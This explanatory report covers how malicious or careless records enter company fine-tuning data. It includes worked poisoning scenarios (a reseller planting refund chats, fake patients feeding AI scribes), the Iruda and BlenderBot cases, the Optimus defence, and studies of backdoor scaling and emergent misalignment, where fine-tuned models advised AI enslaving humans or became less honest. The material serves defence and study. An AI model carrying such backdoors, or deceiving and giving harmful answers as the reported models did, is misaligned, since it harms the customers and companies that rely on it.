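# Malicious Content in Company Fine-Tuning Data: How It Enters, What Review Misses, and What Provenance Records Can Do

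## How company records become training data

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants or alters some of a machine-learning model's training records so that the finished model behaves in ways its owner did not choose. Each planted or altered record is a poisoned example, and the poisoning rate is the share of poisoned examples in the training set.

A company that wants its own assistant usually starts with a base model, a general language model that someone else has trained on a very large body of text, and trains it further on a smaller set of examples from its own business. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any update of the weights that fits a model to a task, including methods such as LoRA,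 which reduce computation by training only a small add-on.

The training examples come from support chats, tickets, internal documents, the ratings users give to answers, and traces, which are step-by-step records of what an AI agent saw and did during a task. Customers, suppliers and strangers on the web write much of this material. Li and colleagues sort attackers by whether they can reach the training data, the model's weights, the add-ons people share online, or a vendor's fine-tuning interface. Research most often assumes the attacker can reach only the data. Someone who can only use a chat window has weaker access to the data, since the company decides which conversations to train on.

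### One conversation on its way into the weights

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a retailer has 50,000 support conversations and wants to use them to train an assistant that answers the way its best staff do. A dishonest reseller wants the assistant to approve refunds on one product line without proof of purchase. It planted 100 of the conversations, a poisoning rate of 0.2%, by opening support chats under different names, without access to the retailer's internal systems.

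In one of those chats, the reseller complains about a faulty product, has no receipt, and keeps arguing until an employee grants a refund as a goodwill gesture. The chat software stores the exchange with a time, an account number and the customer's satisfaction score, and a nightly export copies it into the company's data warehouse. These steps are called collection, the first stage of ingestion, which is the whole process of moving records from business systems into a training dataset.

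The data team then keeps the conversations that ended in a solution and a high score, so that the assistant doesn't learn from bad service. The planted chat passes easily because it ended in a refund and the reseller gave it five stars. Choosing, cleaning and rejecting records before training is called curation. Most curation looks for poor quality, so it can miss a planted record whose quality is excellent.

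Software then removes personal data, replacing names, addresses and order numbers with placeholders. The retailer has good legal reasons to do this. But if the reseller reused a payment card or a delivery address, the company loses its best evidence that the 100 chats had a common author, unless it keeps those details somewhere else. A training example's provenance is its recorded origin and every change made to it.

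A formatting script splits the conversation into a customer message and a staff reply and writes the pair as one line in a long file. The file then goes to approval review, where people or software decide whether a record or dataset may enter training. A person might read a sample, and a guardrail model, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe, might scan the rest. This review misses some planted records, and a guardrail model would normally label a polite conversation about a refund as safe.

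During training, the base model processes the file, usually several times. The team then evaluates the model, often on conversations held back from the same pool. AWS's *Customize a model with distillation in Amazon Bedrock* describes a tuning workflow that automatically splits a single dataset into a training part and a validation part. (AWS is Amazon's cloud division, and Bedrock is its model service.) A good score on such a test is weak evidence about rare cases. If the retailer's model has learned to relax the receipt rule only when a customer mentions the reseller's product line, it has a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. Researchers who plant a backdoor in an experiment know the trigger, so they can measure the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted.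 The retailer can't measure this rate because it doesn't know that a trigger exists.

Poisoned examples can also do damage without a trigger. Li and colleagues use "safety alignment drift" to mean a broad change in a model's safety behaviour after further training, and note that one attack can produce both a backdoor and drift. The retailer's closest equivalent would be an assistant that becomes lax about receipts with everyone. Ordinary test questions have a fair chance of exposing that drift, much better than their chance of exposing the backdoor.

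After release, the same chat software logs the assistant's answers. If the company trains again next year, those answers will be among the records available for training, including any that approved refunds too easily. In a feedback loop like this, a deployed model's outputs, or users' reactions to them, become its next training data.

### Answers to copy and answers to compare

What a planted record can do depends on the kind of fine-tuning it ends up in. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model answers to copy. An example record for the retailer might pair the message "My kettle leaks after five weeks, can I return it?" with the reply "Yes, we take back faulty items for a year, and I have emailed you a label." Training adjusts the weights so that this reply becomes more probable after this message. Formally, it lowers the sum of −log p(wₜ | m, w₁ … wₜ₋₁), where m is the message, wₜ is the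 word at position t of the reply, and p is the probability the model gives that word after everything before it. (Models in fact work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.)

The training loss is usually summed over the reply only, so the model uses the customer's message as context but does not learn to imitate it. An outsider who writes only the customer's messages therefore has to get the reply they want from the company, either by wearing down a staff member, as the reseller did, or by manipulating an AI assistant whose replies the company logs.

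Preference tuning is fine-tuning on ratings or comparisons of answers. A record might contain the same question about the kettle, two replies (one offers a return label, the other sends the customer to the manufacturer) and a mark showing that a user preferred the first. In one common method, a second model learns to give every answer a score s, fitted so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). Further training then pushes the assistant towards answers with high scores. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Tuning, a service that trains models on a customer's own files, gives the example of a question about vacation policy, in which positive feedback on an answer reinforces it and the model reuses it in similar contexts. Anyone who can click the thumbs-up button can therefore add directly to the ratings the model learns from, without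 first having to persuade a member of staff.

### Who can write into the records

The retailer's outsiders do most of their writing at the collection stage, but they keep some influence further along, and other people join them.

| Stage | Who can write or change something | What they can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Customers | Chats, tickets, reviews, attachments |
| | Suppliers | Product sheets, manuals, contracts |
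| | Staff | Replies, notes, internal guides |
| | AI agents | Drafts, summaries, traces, and any web text they copy into them |
| Selection | Customers and staff | Scores and tags that the filters rely on |
| Removal of personal data, formatting | Engineers, contractors, rewriting software | Wording, labels, links back to the source |
| Approval | Reviewers | Which records stay, and sometimes their text |
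| Training, evaluation and release | Machine-learning staff, the tuning vendor | The final dataset, added synthetic examples, test questions |
| Logging | Every user, and the new model | The next dataset |

Companies should be more suspicious of their own staff than they might like. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) treats routine insider access as the main threat in hospitals. The attackers it considers are radiology technicians, documentation personnel, data analysts and research coordinators, who add to the data as part of their jobs but have no access to model code or training infrastructure. They don't need that access, because a few hundred records can be enough to compromise a model in the laboratory studies the paper collects.

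### Fake patients and AI scribes

One of the eight scenarios that Abtahi and colleagues construct requires no insider. It concerns AI scribes, systems that listen to a medical consultation and write it up for the patient's record. An attacker recruits 200 to 500 people, who book ordinary appointments across a health system over 12 to 18 months and present scripted histories. Fake patients from a chosen demographic group might describe atypical heart symptoms, play them down, and use agreed phrases. The scribe accurately records what they say, and the notes enter the health record as primary clinical documentation.

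When the health system later retrains its clinical models on the accumulated records, the fake visits make up less than 0.1% of the data. Abtahi and colleagues argue that this would be enough to teach the models a systematic bias, such as treating these symptoms as harmless in these patients. The notes may feed several systems, including diagnostic assistants and resource-allocation tools. If the scribe also retrains on its own notes, this creates a feedback loop.

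A clinician writes the diagnosis in each note, so the attacker, like the retailer's reseller, doesn't write the half of the record that matters. The attacker may still get the diagnosis they need without anyone at the hospital making a mistake. The actors are presumably healthy, so their tests would come back normal, and a conscientious doctor would record a benign finding next to the scripted phrases.

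Ordinary fraud checks might miss the scheme, since the visits took place and the bills are accurate. Catching it means comparing visits across many patients, which privacy law makes difficult. Abtahi and colleagues point to the American health privacy law HIPAA and the European GDPR, and add that anti-discrimination rules make it risky to flag "suspicious" patients or turn them away. Both privacy laws allow security monitoring, and Abtahi and colleagues describe the difficulty as an operational one that a hospital can resolve with formal protocols and a documented justification. They report that most institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies in identifiable records because of the compliance risk.

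Abtahi and colleagues estimate that this scenario would cost US$100 to US$400 per recruit, or US$20,000 to US$200,000 in total, though their summary table appears to start the range at US$50,000. Either figure looks like an underestimate, because it leaves out the work of keeping several hundred paid recruits quiet for a year and a half. The researchers give the scenario their lowest confidence rating and list it as "Novel; no precedent". They describe all eight scenarios as threat modelling, "not documented incidents", and the success rates they draw on come from controlled experiments.

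The paper by Abtahi and colleagues describes no case of a deployed company model that someone compromised through the company's own records. It gives reasons to think the parts of such an attack exist, but doesn't establish whether anyone has combined them. The lack of a precedent is limited reassurance, because they estimate, from expert judgment, that a hospital would need more than a year to discover the scribe attack, if it ever did.

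### Prompts, document stores and weights

People often use "poisoning" for three different things, and they need different repairs.

In prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads while in use. A customer might hide one in an attachment that the retailer's assistant opens. This does not change the model's weights. The effect lasts while the text remains in the model's working context, usually one conversation or one task. Closing the session or removing the attachment ends the effect, but does not undo anything the model has already done, such as issuing a refund. An assistant that keeps notes between sessions can carry the instruction forward, and then someone has to remove it from the notes as well.

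Many company assistants also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a store of documents before answering and paste what they find into the prompt. An attacker who alters a document in the store affects every user whose question brings it up. In an example from *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the original chest X-ray report describes no acute disease and a heart of normal size. The poisoned version describes mild enlargement of the heart and slight opacities at the base of both lungs, in the same dry style. Such a document does harm until the company deletes or corrects it and refreshes the search index and any saved copies, none of which requires changing the model.

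Poisoned examples are much harder to remove once a model has trained on them. Abtahi and colleagues stress that the false association is then stored in the weights, so the wrong answers look like the model's normal output. The association is present in every conversation, and deleting the original record afterwards does not remove it. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) points out that an attacker needs access only to the training data pipeline, not to the deployed system, and the resulting faults are difficult to detect and repair after release.

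Microsoft's Copilot Tuning takes a snapshot of the files a user selects for tuning a model in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. Microsoft tells administrators that later edits to the files do not reach the snapshot and that the agent must be retrained to include them. The retention policies on the original files do not apply to the snapshot either. If a firm corrects a bad supplier document in SharePoint, the correction therefore does not change a model already tuned on it. Deleting the tuned agent deletes both the model and the snapshot.

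The dependable remedy is to retrain from a base model that predates the poisoning and leave out the bad records, which requires knowing which records are bad. Corrective training on the damaged model costs less but is less certain to work. Li and colleagues write that attackers aim, among other things, for their attacks to survive further fine-tuning and safety repairs. In their experiments, defences built for one phase of the process rarely worked against attacks from another.

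The same sentence can also move from one category to the next. For example, an injected instruction leads the retailer's assistant to give a bad answer. The log stores both, and the pair later ends up in a fine-tuning file.

### What current services train on, and who approves it

Amazon Bedrock offers the most direct way to train a model on company logs. Its distillation service trains a small, cheap "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". A company can use its invocation logs, the stored records of what users sent to a model and what the model replied, as the training data. AWS's *Option 2* (2026), the guide to this method in draft documentation for Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, includes a sample log entry with the tags "CustomerService", "ComplaintResolution" and "High" priority. The company's software attaches such tags when it calls the model, and the company can later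 use them to filter the logs.

A company can use the logs in two ways. Bedrock can take only the logged prompts and have the teacher model answer them again, or it can train the student model directly on the logged prompts and answers. The first is the default, according to AWS's *InvocationLogsConfig*. It is also safer for a company worried about manipulated answers, because it discards the old ones, but a hostile prompt still reaches the teacher and can corrupt the new answer too. Training on the logged answers is faster and cheaper, according to AWS, but Bedrock then leaves out its own techniques for generating additional training data, and those techniques may produce a better student model. AWS's *Option 2* page describes the same logs and filters for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers.

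This route has few checks. The firm must give Bedrock permission to read the logs. It can filter them by tag and run a script to validate the dataset before the job starts. AWS's *Analyze the results of a model customization job* explains that when the job ends, the firm receives a list of accepted and rejected prompts with reasons. The firm can also order a separate evaluation of the model. AWS's instructions for the log route don't describe a step where a person approves individual records.

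Filtering can also raise the share of malicious conversations in the retailer's training data. Bedrock accepts at most 15,000 prompts or prompt-response pairs for a distillation job, so the retailer has to leave out most of its 50,000 conversations. A random sample of 15,000 would contain about 30 of the reseller's 100 conversations. But the reseller's conversations are all complaints, so if the retailer filters for complaints and ends up with 15,000 of them, all 100 may be included, and the poisoning rate would rise from 0.2% to about 0.67%.

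Microsoft listed documents, knowledge articles and transcripts as data that Copilot Tuning could train on. Administrators decided who could tune a model, and the user who did the tuning chose the files. Administrators could leave the service open to everyone with a Copilot licence (the default for eligible organisations), restrict it to named people, or switch it off. Under the restricted setting, anyone else had to submit a request with a business justification, which an administrator approved or refused. This is a sensible control on access, but the administrator was approving the user, not the files, so it was up to that user to notice if a supplier had inserted something malicious deep in a manual.

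That version of the service has since closed to new work. According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a repost of Microsoft's customer notice, Microsoft was to discard any tuning run unfinished on August 20, 2026, but agents with tuned models would keep running. Microsoft planned to bring tuning back in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, with a public preview from September 2026 and general release from December.

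The replacement appears to learn more often and from more kinds of record. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026), the June announcement of a private preview, describes a system that applies reinforcement learning to a company's data and workflows and "improves continuously as it learns from each interaction". Transcripts and knowledge bases are among the planned inputs. Microsoft writes that all of this stays inside the company's compliance boundary, which protects the data from leaking out but doesn't address hostile messages that the company receives from its customers.

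OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, according to its *Deprecations* page. Since May 7, 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on the platform have been unable to start. Since July 2, the same has applied to organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining active customers will lose the ability to create new jobs on January 6, 2027. These cut-offs depend on a customer's history with the service, not on the contents of its training files.

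Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. A firm that discovers a poisoned example in the spring of 2027 could therefore have a working model that it can no longer retrain on OpenAI's platform. It would have to switch the model off or start again on another platform.

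## Chats from the public: Iruda and BlenderBot 3

### Iruda

Iruda, also written Lee Luda, was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The Seoul start-up Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 and withdrew it about three weeks later, after it produced insults about minorities and, according to users, details from private messages. The case is a good example of how much can go wrong with company records when nobody is trying to corrupt them.

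Scatter Lab already ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love. Users of Science of Love gave the app their conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app, and received dating advice based on them. The country's privacy regulator later found that Scatter Lab had trained Iruda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from some 600,000 users of the two apps. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, a summary of the regulator's decision, the company also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database of replies. When someone wrote to Iruda, the software picked one of those messages and sent it.

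Iruda's replies were therefore sentences that real people had written in private. *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (Singh, 2021) reports that the bot used a racist slur for Black people and answered "disgusting" when asked about lesbians. An agency report in the South China Morning Post also names disabled people and the #MeToo movement as targets. By then the bot had attracted more than 750,000 users. Users of Science of Love also began to suspect that their chats were leaking. *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection* (Choi) describes reports that real names and bank account numbers had come out unaltered.

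Scatter Lab could have stopped any one of these replies by deleting the message from the database, but that would not have undone whatever the algorithms had learned from the 9.4 billion training messages.

The company's first response was that it had de-identified all its training data. The regulator found that it had made no attempt to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages, as Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, reports. Scatter Lab had also published AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages, and left them there from October 2019 to January 2021. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 place names, as well as people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. (Future of Privacy Forum writes that the place names left out districts and neighbourhoods.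 Jo and the Korean law firm Shin & Kim describe them as names of districts and neighbourhoods, which would make people much easier to identify.)

On April 28, 2021, the regulator found eight violations of privacy law and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about US$92,900, or roughly 15 US cents for each of the 600,000 users. Its central finding was that users had not properly consented, because nobody could have guessed from the phrase "new service development" in the login terms that a chatbot would use their messages. Scatter Lab had also kept the data of people who had closed their accounts, processed information about users' sex lives without separate consent, and collected data from children under 14 without asking their guardians.

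None of the eight violations concerned hate speech. A company that had obtained proper consent could have built the same bigoted bot from the same messages without breaking the rules the regulator applied.

The legal dispute has continued since the bot was shut down. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that a Seoul court ordered the company on June 12, 2025, to pay up to 400,000 won per plaintiff. The court rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data well enough and that its training counted as scientific research. Scatter Lab has appealed, according to MLex's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. At the maximum rate, payments to about 260 plaintiffs would equal the regulator's entire penalty.

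### BlenderBot 3

Meta collected chats from the public more carefully. In August 2022 it opened a website where people could talk to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights that could search the internet. Users had to be adults in the United States and accept terms that let Meta release their chats for research. They could withhold individual conversations, and Meta tried to remove identifying details from the rest before using them. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x.

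Users could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and after a thumbs down the site asked why. Only 31% of users ever rated a reply, and their ratings covered about 4.5% of the bot's messages.

By a rough measure, about a quarter of the conversations were hostile. Xu and colleagues counted a conversation as adversarial if the bot's safety classifier, a kind of guardrail model, had flagged more than 5% of its messages. This gave 60,128 conversations, or 26%, though in their introduction they put the share of participants at about 30%. They admit that the cut-off is fairly arbitrary. The share also depended on publicity. A small advertising trial before the launch attracted far less hostility than the site did after journalists wrote about it. A retailer's support desk would probably get a level of hostility closer to the trial's.

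Xu and colleagues then paid crowdworkers to judge about 13,000 individual messages, with three people judging each one.

| Crowdworkers' judgment | Human messages | Bot messages |
|---|---|---|
| Good, in standard conversations | 75.4% | 85.5% |
| Good, in adversarial conversations | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Bad, in all conversations | 33.6% | 16.9% |
| Inappropriate, in all conversations | 10.3% | 1.1% |

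Most of the bad messages were not offensive. Less than a third of the bad human messages, and only about one in fifteen of the bad bot messages, were labeled "inappropriate". The rest ignored the previous message, drifted off topic, were repetitive or made no sense. A toxicity filter, which looks for abusive or otherwise harmful language, would miss nearly all of the bot's bad replies, which are what supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate.

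The users' ratings were only a rough guide to quality. Crowdworkers judged 89.7% of the liked replies to be good, compared with 82.5% of the replies that nobody had rated. They also saw nothing wrong with 45.8% of the replies that users had marked as inappropriate. Trolling alone doesn't seem to explain this disagreement, since Xu and colleagues found it nearly as high in standard conversations as in hostile ones. They also suggest that many hostile users still gave honest ratings.

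### Helpers and trolls

Meta's researchers had studied trolls separately in *Learning from Data in the Mixed Adversarial Non-Adversarial Case* (Ju and colleagues, 2022). Their main finding was that judging users works better than judging examples one at a time, because a troll tends to misbehave more than once.

Xu and colleagues borrowed one of the methods. They split the ratings into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and had it predict the ratings in the remaining part, repeating this until every rating had a prediction. They then threw out all the ratings from any user whose rate of disagreement with the predictions was above a threshold.

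Cleaning up the public's ratings slightly improved a model's accuracy at telling good replies from bad ones, from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 judgments from paid crowdworkers instead gave 88.8%, even though the public had supplied about four times as many ratings. Training on both gave 89.2%.

The method also depends on people having a history. The reseller in the retailer example opened chats under many different names, which leaves almost nothing to count for each one. And a user who disagrees with the majority for good reasons looks exactly like a troll. (Deliberate manipulation of ratings is a larger subject, with its own experiments.)

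### What the public's chats were worth

Xu and colleagues next labelled the bot's replies throughout the collection, using a model trained on the crowdworkers' judgments, the users' ratings and some existing safety datasets. They then trained the chatbot to imitate the replies labelled good and avoid those labelled bad. For each word of a bad reply, the training raised the probability of an alternative from among the chatbot's own likely predictions.

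The first test used a small version of the bot with 3 billion parameters. Before it trained on the public's chats, 83.3% of its replies counted as good. Training on all the bot's messages without filtering gave 84.2%, and also training it to imitate all the human messages gave 79.0%. Training with labelled data gave 90.4%. The same model produced both the labels and these scores, so the scores probably overstate the gain from labelled data. Word overlap with expert-written replies, a measure that doesn't have this problem, rose only from 16.5 to 17.5.

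The better evidence comes from people who judged the full-size model. In a test of 213 conversations that left out unsafe ones, crowdworkers called 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies good, compared with 94.4% for BlenderBot 3x, which had gone through three rounds of training. In live use, the public gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's replies and 2.12% of BlenderBot 3's. The chats were therefore useful, but only after someone had paid for thousands of careful labels.

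The full-size model also gave fewer inappropriate replies. Crowdworkers judged 0.4% of them inappropriate, compared with 1.3% for BlenderBot 3. The team had labelled its training data using an updated safety classifier as well as the labelling model. The small version was trained without the classifier's check and became no safer. In the most hostile conversations, it gave a safe reply 64.2% of the time before the filtered training and 59.8% afterwards. Xu and colleagues suspect that the labelling model had to judge too many things besides safety, and that it labelled some unsafe replies as good.

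The team had more success when it kept the hostile messages and replaced the bot's unsafe replies with a polite refusal to discuss the subject. With one stock refusal, the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations rose to 99.4%, but the chatbot also began to refuse in ordinary conversations, and its share of good replies fell to 39.7%. The team then varied the wording and added harmless messages with the refusal as an example of a bad reply. After that, the small chatbot was safe 99.6% of the time in the most hostile conversations, and its share of good replies recovered to 90.4%.

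### Optimus: assuming the worst about the data

BlenderBot 3 and the models of its generation are now outdated too. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) update the idea of replacing replies and turn it into a general defence. They assume that a company trusts its base model and its own training software but cannot trust its fine-tuning conversations at all. An attacker may have planted abuse in the conversations, or the company may have copied them, without any attacker involved, from a forum where people are often abusive.

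Optimus shows each conversation to a safety-trained chat model and prompts it to judge whether writing the next turn would be safe. If the model gives "no" a probability of at least 50%, Optimus flags the record. It then replaces the flagged reply with either a stock apology or a sympathetic answer that a model writes for that conversation. Cheruvu and colleagues call the replacements "healing data". The company fine-tunes its base model on the repaired dataset.

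The last step is preference tuning. Each record contains a message x, the healed reply h and the original toxic reply t. The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the weights to make the average of this expression as large as possible:

log σ( β · [ log( π(h|x) / π₀(h|x) ) − log( π(t|x) / π₀(t|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability under a copy of the model frozen before this step, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The expression grows as the healed reply becomes more probable, and the toxic reply less probable, than under the frozen copy. A smaller β lets the model move further from the copy.

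Cheruvu and colleagues tested this on three models, of which Llama-2-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, was the hardest to protect. Their clean data was small talk between paid crowdworkers. In one test, they made 30% of the training set openly offensive. In another, 10% of it contained subtler problems: replies that agree with a toxic statement, express a prejudice, or overlook signs that the user is in distress. They then sent the trained model 1,000 toxic messages and counted the toxic replies. The table shows the results for Llama-2-Chat when replacement replies were written for each conversation.

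| Treatment of the data | Offensive: Optimus's own classifier | Offensive: OpenAI's filter | Subtle: Optimus's own classifier | Subtle: OpenAI's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No toxic records in the data | 8.8% | 8.8% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Toxic records, no defence | 50.8% | 50.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Flagged records deleted | 28.2% | 38.0% | 44.1% | 53.0% |
| Flagged replies replaced | 7.1% | 27.5% | 7.6% | 19.5% |
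| Replies replaced, then preference tuning | 1.2% | 15.4% | 3.2% | 9.7% |

Deleting the flagged records worked surprisingly poorly, even with a classifier that does well on standard measures. A likely reason is that deletion removes the hostile messages along with the bad replies, so the only hostile messages left in the training data are those the filter missed, all of which have toxic replies. Replacing the bad replies instead gives the model many examples of decent answers to hostile messages.

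OpenAI's filter did worst on the subtle problems. It found only 36.5% of the replies that overlooked a user's distress, because such replies often contain no rude words. StarDSS, a rival defence that uses a guardrail model to score each part of a reply, left the rate of toxic replies at 54.3% for much the same reason.

Cheruvu and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment in which software agents pose as ordinary users of a chatbot that keeps retraining on its recent conversations. The agents planted a trigger phrase that produced toxic replies 62% of the time, and Optimus reduced that rate to 0.04%. However, the model was small and old, and the backdoor was toxic, whereas a polite conversation about a refund would contain nothing for Optimus to flag.

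The main claim for Optimus, that it tolerates a classifier that misses 85% of one type of toxic record, holds for two of the three subtle types. The exception is replies that agree with toxic statements, which were the most common type. When the classifier missed 85% of these, the finished model still gave toxic replies 46% of the time. The classifier used to measure these rates finds only about 60% of toxic replies, so the true rates are probably higher throughout. Optimus also doesn't try to preserve the base model's safety training, which the fine-tuning may weaken.

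The extra training time is a smaller problem. In the one case Cheruvu and colleagues timed, training took 2.49 hours with Optimus and 1.22 hours without it, not counting the time to write the replacement replies.

### When bad examples spread

An assistant that trains on a wrong answer about returns will give wrong answers about returns, but sometimes the damage from merely bad records spreads far beyond their subject.

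The best-known evidence is *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were what they called misaligned, including recommendations that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

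The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour did not appear. So in the original experiment, the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would provide such code without a warning, as well as the code itself. If so, a company should worry about carelessness or deceit in its staff's replies even when the subject is trivial.

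Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions for their striking answers. On a wider set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was much lower, at about 6%. Some of the fine-tuned models also often gave incoherent answers, which raises the objection that they were simply broken. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) largely answers that objection. Its models, trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining coherent in 99% of cases. Bad advice in plain language is also much closer to what a support desk might have in its logs.

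These training sets consisted entirely of bad examples, but a company's logs also contain good ones. Researchers at OpenAI tested mixtures of the two in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025). Broad misalignment appeared once the share of bad data reached between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject, and a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse it. *LLMs Learn to Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) is more worrying because it found that honest behaviour fell by more than 20% when only 1% of the data in an ordinary fine-tuning task was misaligned. These results can both be right because the two studies measure different things.

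A few hundred careless replies among 50,000 probably won't make a retailer's assistant hostile to customers. The risk is greater when a company trains a specialised model on the records of one badly run team, because most of the examples could share the same fault.

### Cleaning data when nobody is attacking

Even without an attacker, a company has to deal with abuse, errors, outdated policy and private data before it trains on its records. A toxicity filter detects only the abuse, and it needs regular retraining to do that well. BlenderBot 3's original safety classifier scored 51.4 out of 100 at finding unsafe messages in the deployment data, while an updated version trained on labelled examples from the same deployment scored 98.4. The comparison somewhat understates the original classifier's ability, because it had already screened replies during the deployment and the unsafe ones that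 remained were those it had missed.

Deleting every conversation in which a customer is abusive would also be a mistake, because the retailer's assistant will encounter angry customers and needs examples of how a good employee answers them. The Meta and Optimus results both suggest keeping the customer's message, checking the reply, and rewriting it if necessary.

A toxicity filter misses errors in polite writing. To find them, someone who knows the subject has to review the text, or the company has to compare it with a source it trusts, such as its current product manual. For code, a security scanner can catch some of the vulnerabilities.

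Outdated policy is harder to catch because the records were correct when staff wrote them. Suppose the retailer used to take back faulty items for a year and has since cut this to six months. It may have thousands of courteous, highly rated replies that promise customers a year, and a reviewer who sees only the text can't tell that anything is wrong. To find these replies, the company needs the date of each reply and of each policy change. It can then remove or rewrite the outdated ones. But the formatting script could easily drop the dates when it reduces each chat to a message and a reply, and then the company can't do this check.

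Private data needs separate tools. Pattern-matching software is good at finding phone numbers and bank account numbers. It does less well with names, and worse with details that identify someone only in combination, like the first names, places and relationships in the messages that Scatter Lab left on GitHub. The company also has to check whether it may still use a record. If a customer closes an account or withdraws consent, the company should delete their chats before the next training run, which it can do only if it still knows which chats were theirs.

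## How many bad examples it takes

The reseller's 100 conversations make up 0.2% of the retailer's 50,000. Whether 100 is enough to plant a backdoor depends partly on whether that takes a certain share of the dataset or a certain number of examples.

Suppose the backdoor needs 0.2% of the data. If the retailer collects ten times as many conversations, the reseller has to plant 1,000 of them instead of 100, which is far more work and easier to notice. A larger dataset therefore makes the company safer. But if the backdoor needs 100 examples regardless of the dataset's size, growth gives no protection. It may even help the reseller, because a busier support desk offers more chances to plant them.

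There is reason to expect that, for backdoors, the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the data. A clean record counteracts a backdoor only if it contains the trigger and shows the right behaviour. Most clean records don't contain the trigger, so a model can learn from all of them and still learn the backdoor. When harmful behaviour has no trigger, every good answer counteracts it, which may be why broad misalignment depended on the share of bad data in OpenAI's experiments with mixed datasets.

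### The same number in larger datasets

The largest test of this question is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers began with pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. In each training set they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.0035% of the text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

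Few companies pretrain their own models, so the fine-tuning experiments matter more here. Souly and colleagues took Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally refuses harmful requests, and tried to train it to comply when a trigger was present. Their datasets contained harmless instructions with ordinary answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. The last two kinds always appeared in equal numbers. The team varied the dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000 records, shuffled the records, trained for a single pass, and repeated each setting five times.

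The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the models went on refusing. Souly and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. As k grows, 0.86^k shrinks quickly towards zero, and dataset size stops mattering. According to the formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 records for a success rate of 80%, and about 34 among 100,000, so the required share falls from 3% to 0.03%. These figures are approximate. The formula can't go above 86%, for example, but one model trained with 100 poisoned examples complied 96% of the time. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

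They then repeated the work on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In one task, the poisoned examples trained the model to answer in German after a trigger. The researchers used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers, and at each size the success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The evidence is weaker for the largest dataset because the researchers ran most of its settings only once. The task with harmful requests showed the same pattern, but GPT-3.5-Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama. The researchers couldn't tell why, because OpenAI doesn't publish details of how its service trains models.

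The training settings mattered much more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues raised the service's learning-rate setting from 1 to 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. A company might well change this setting to improve its assistant without considering security.

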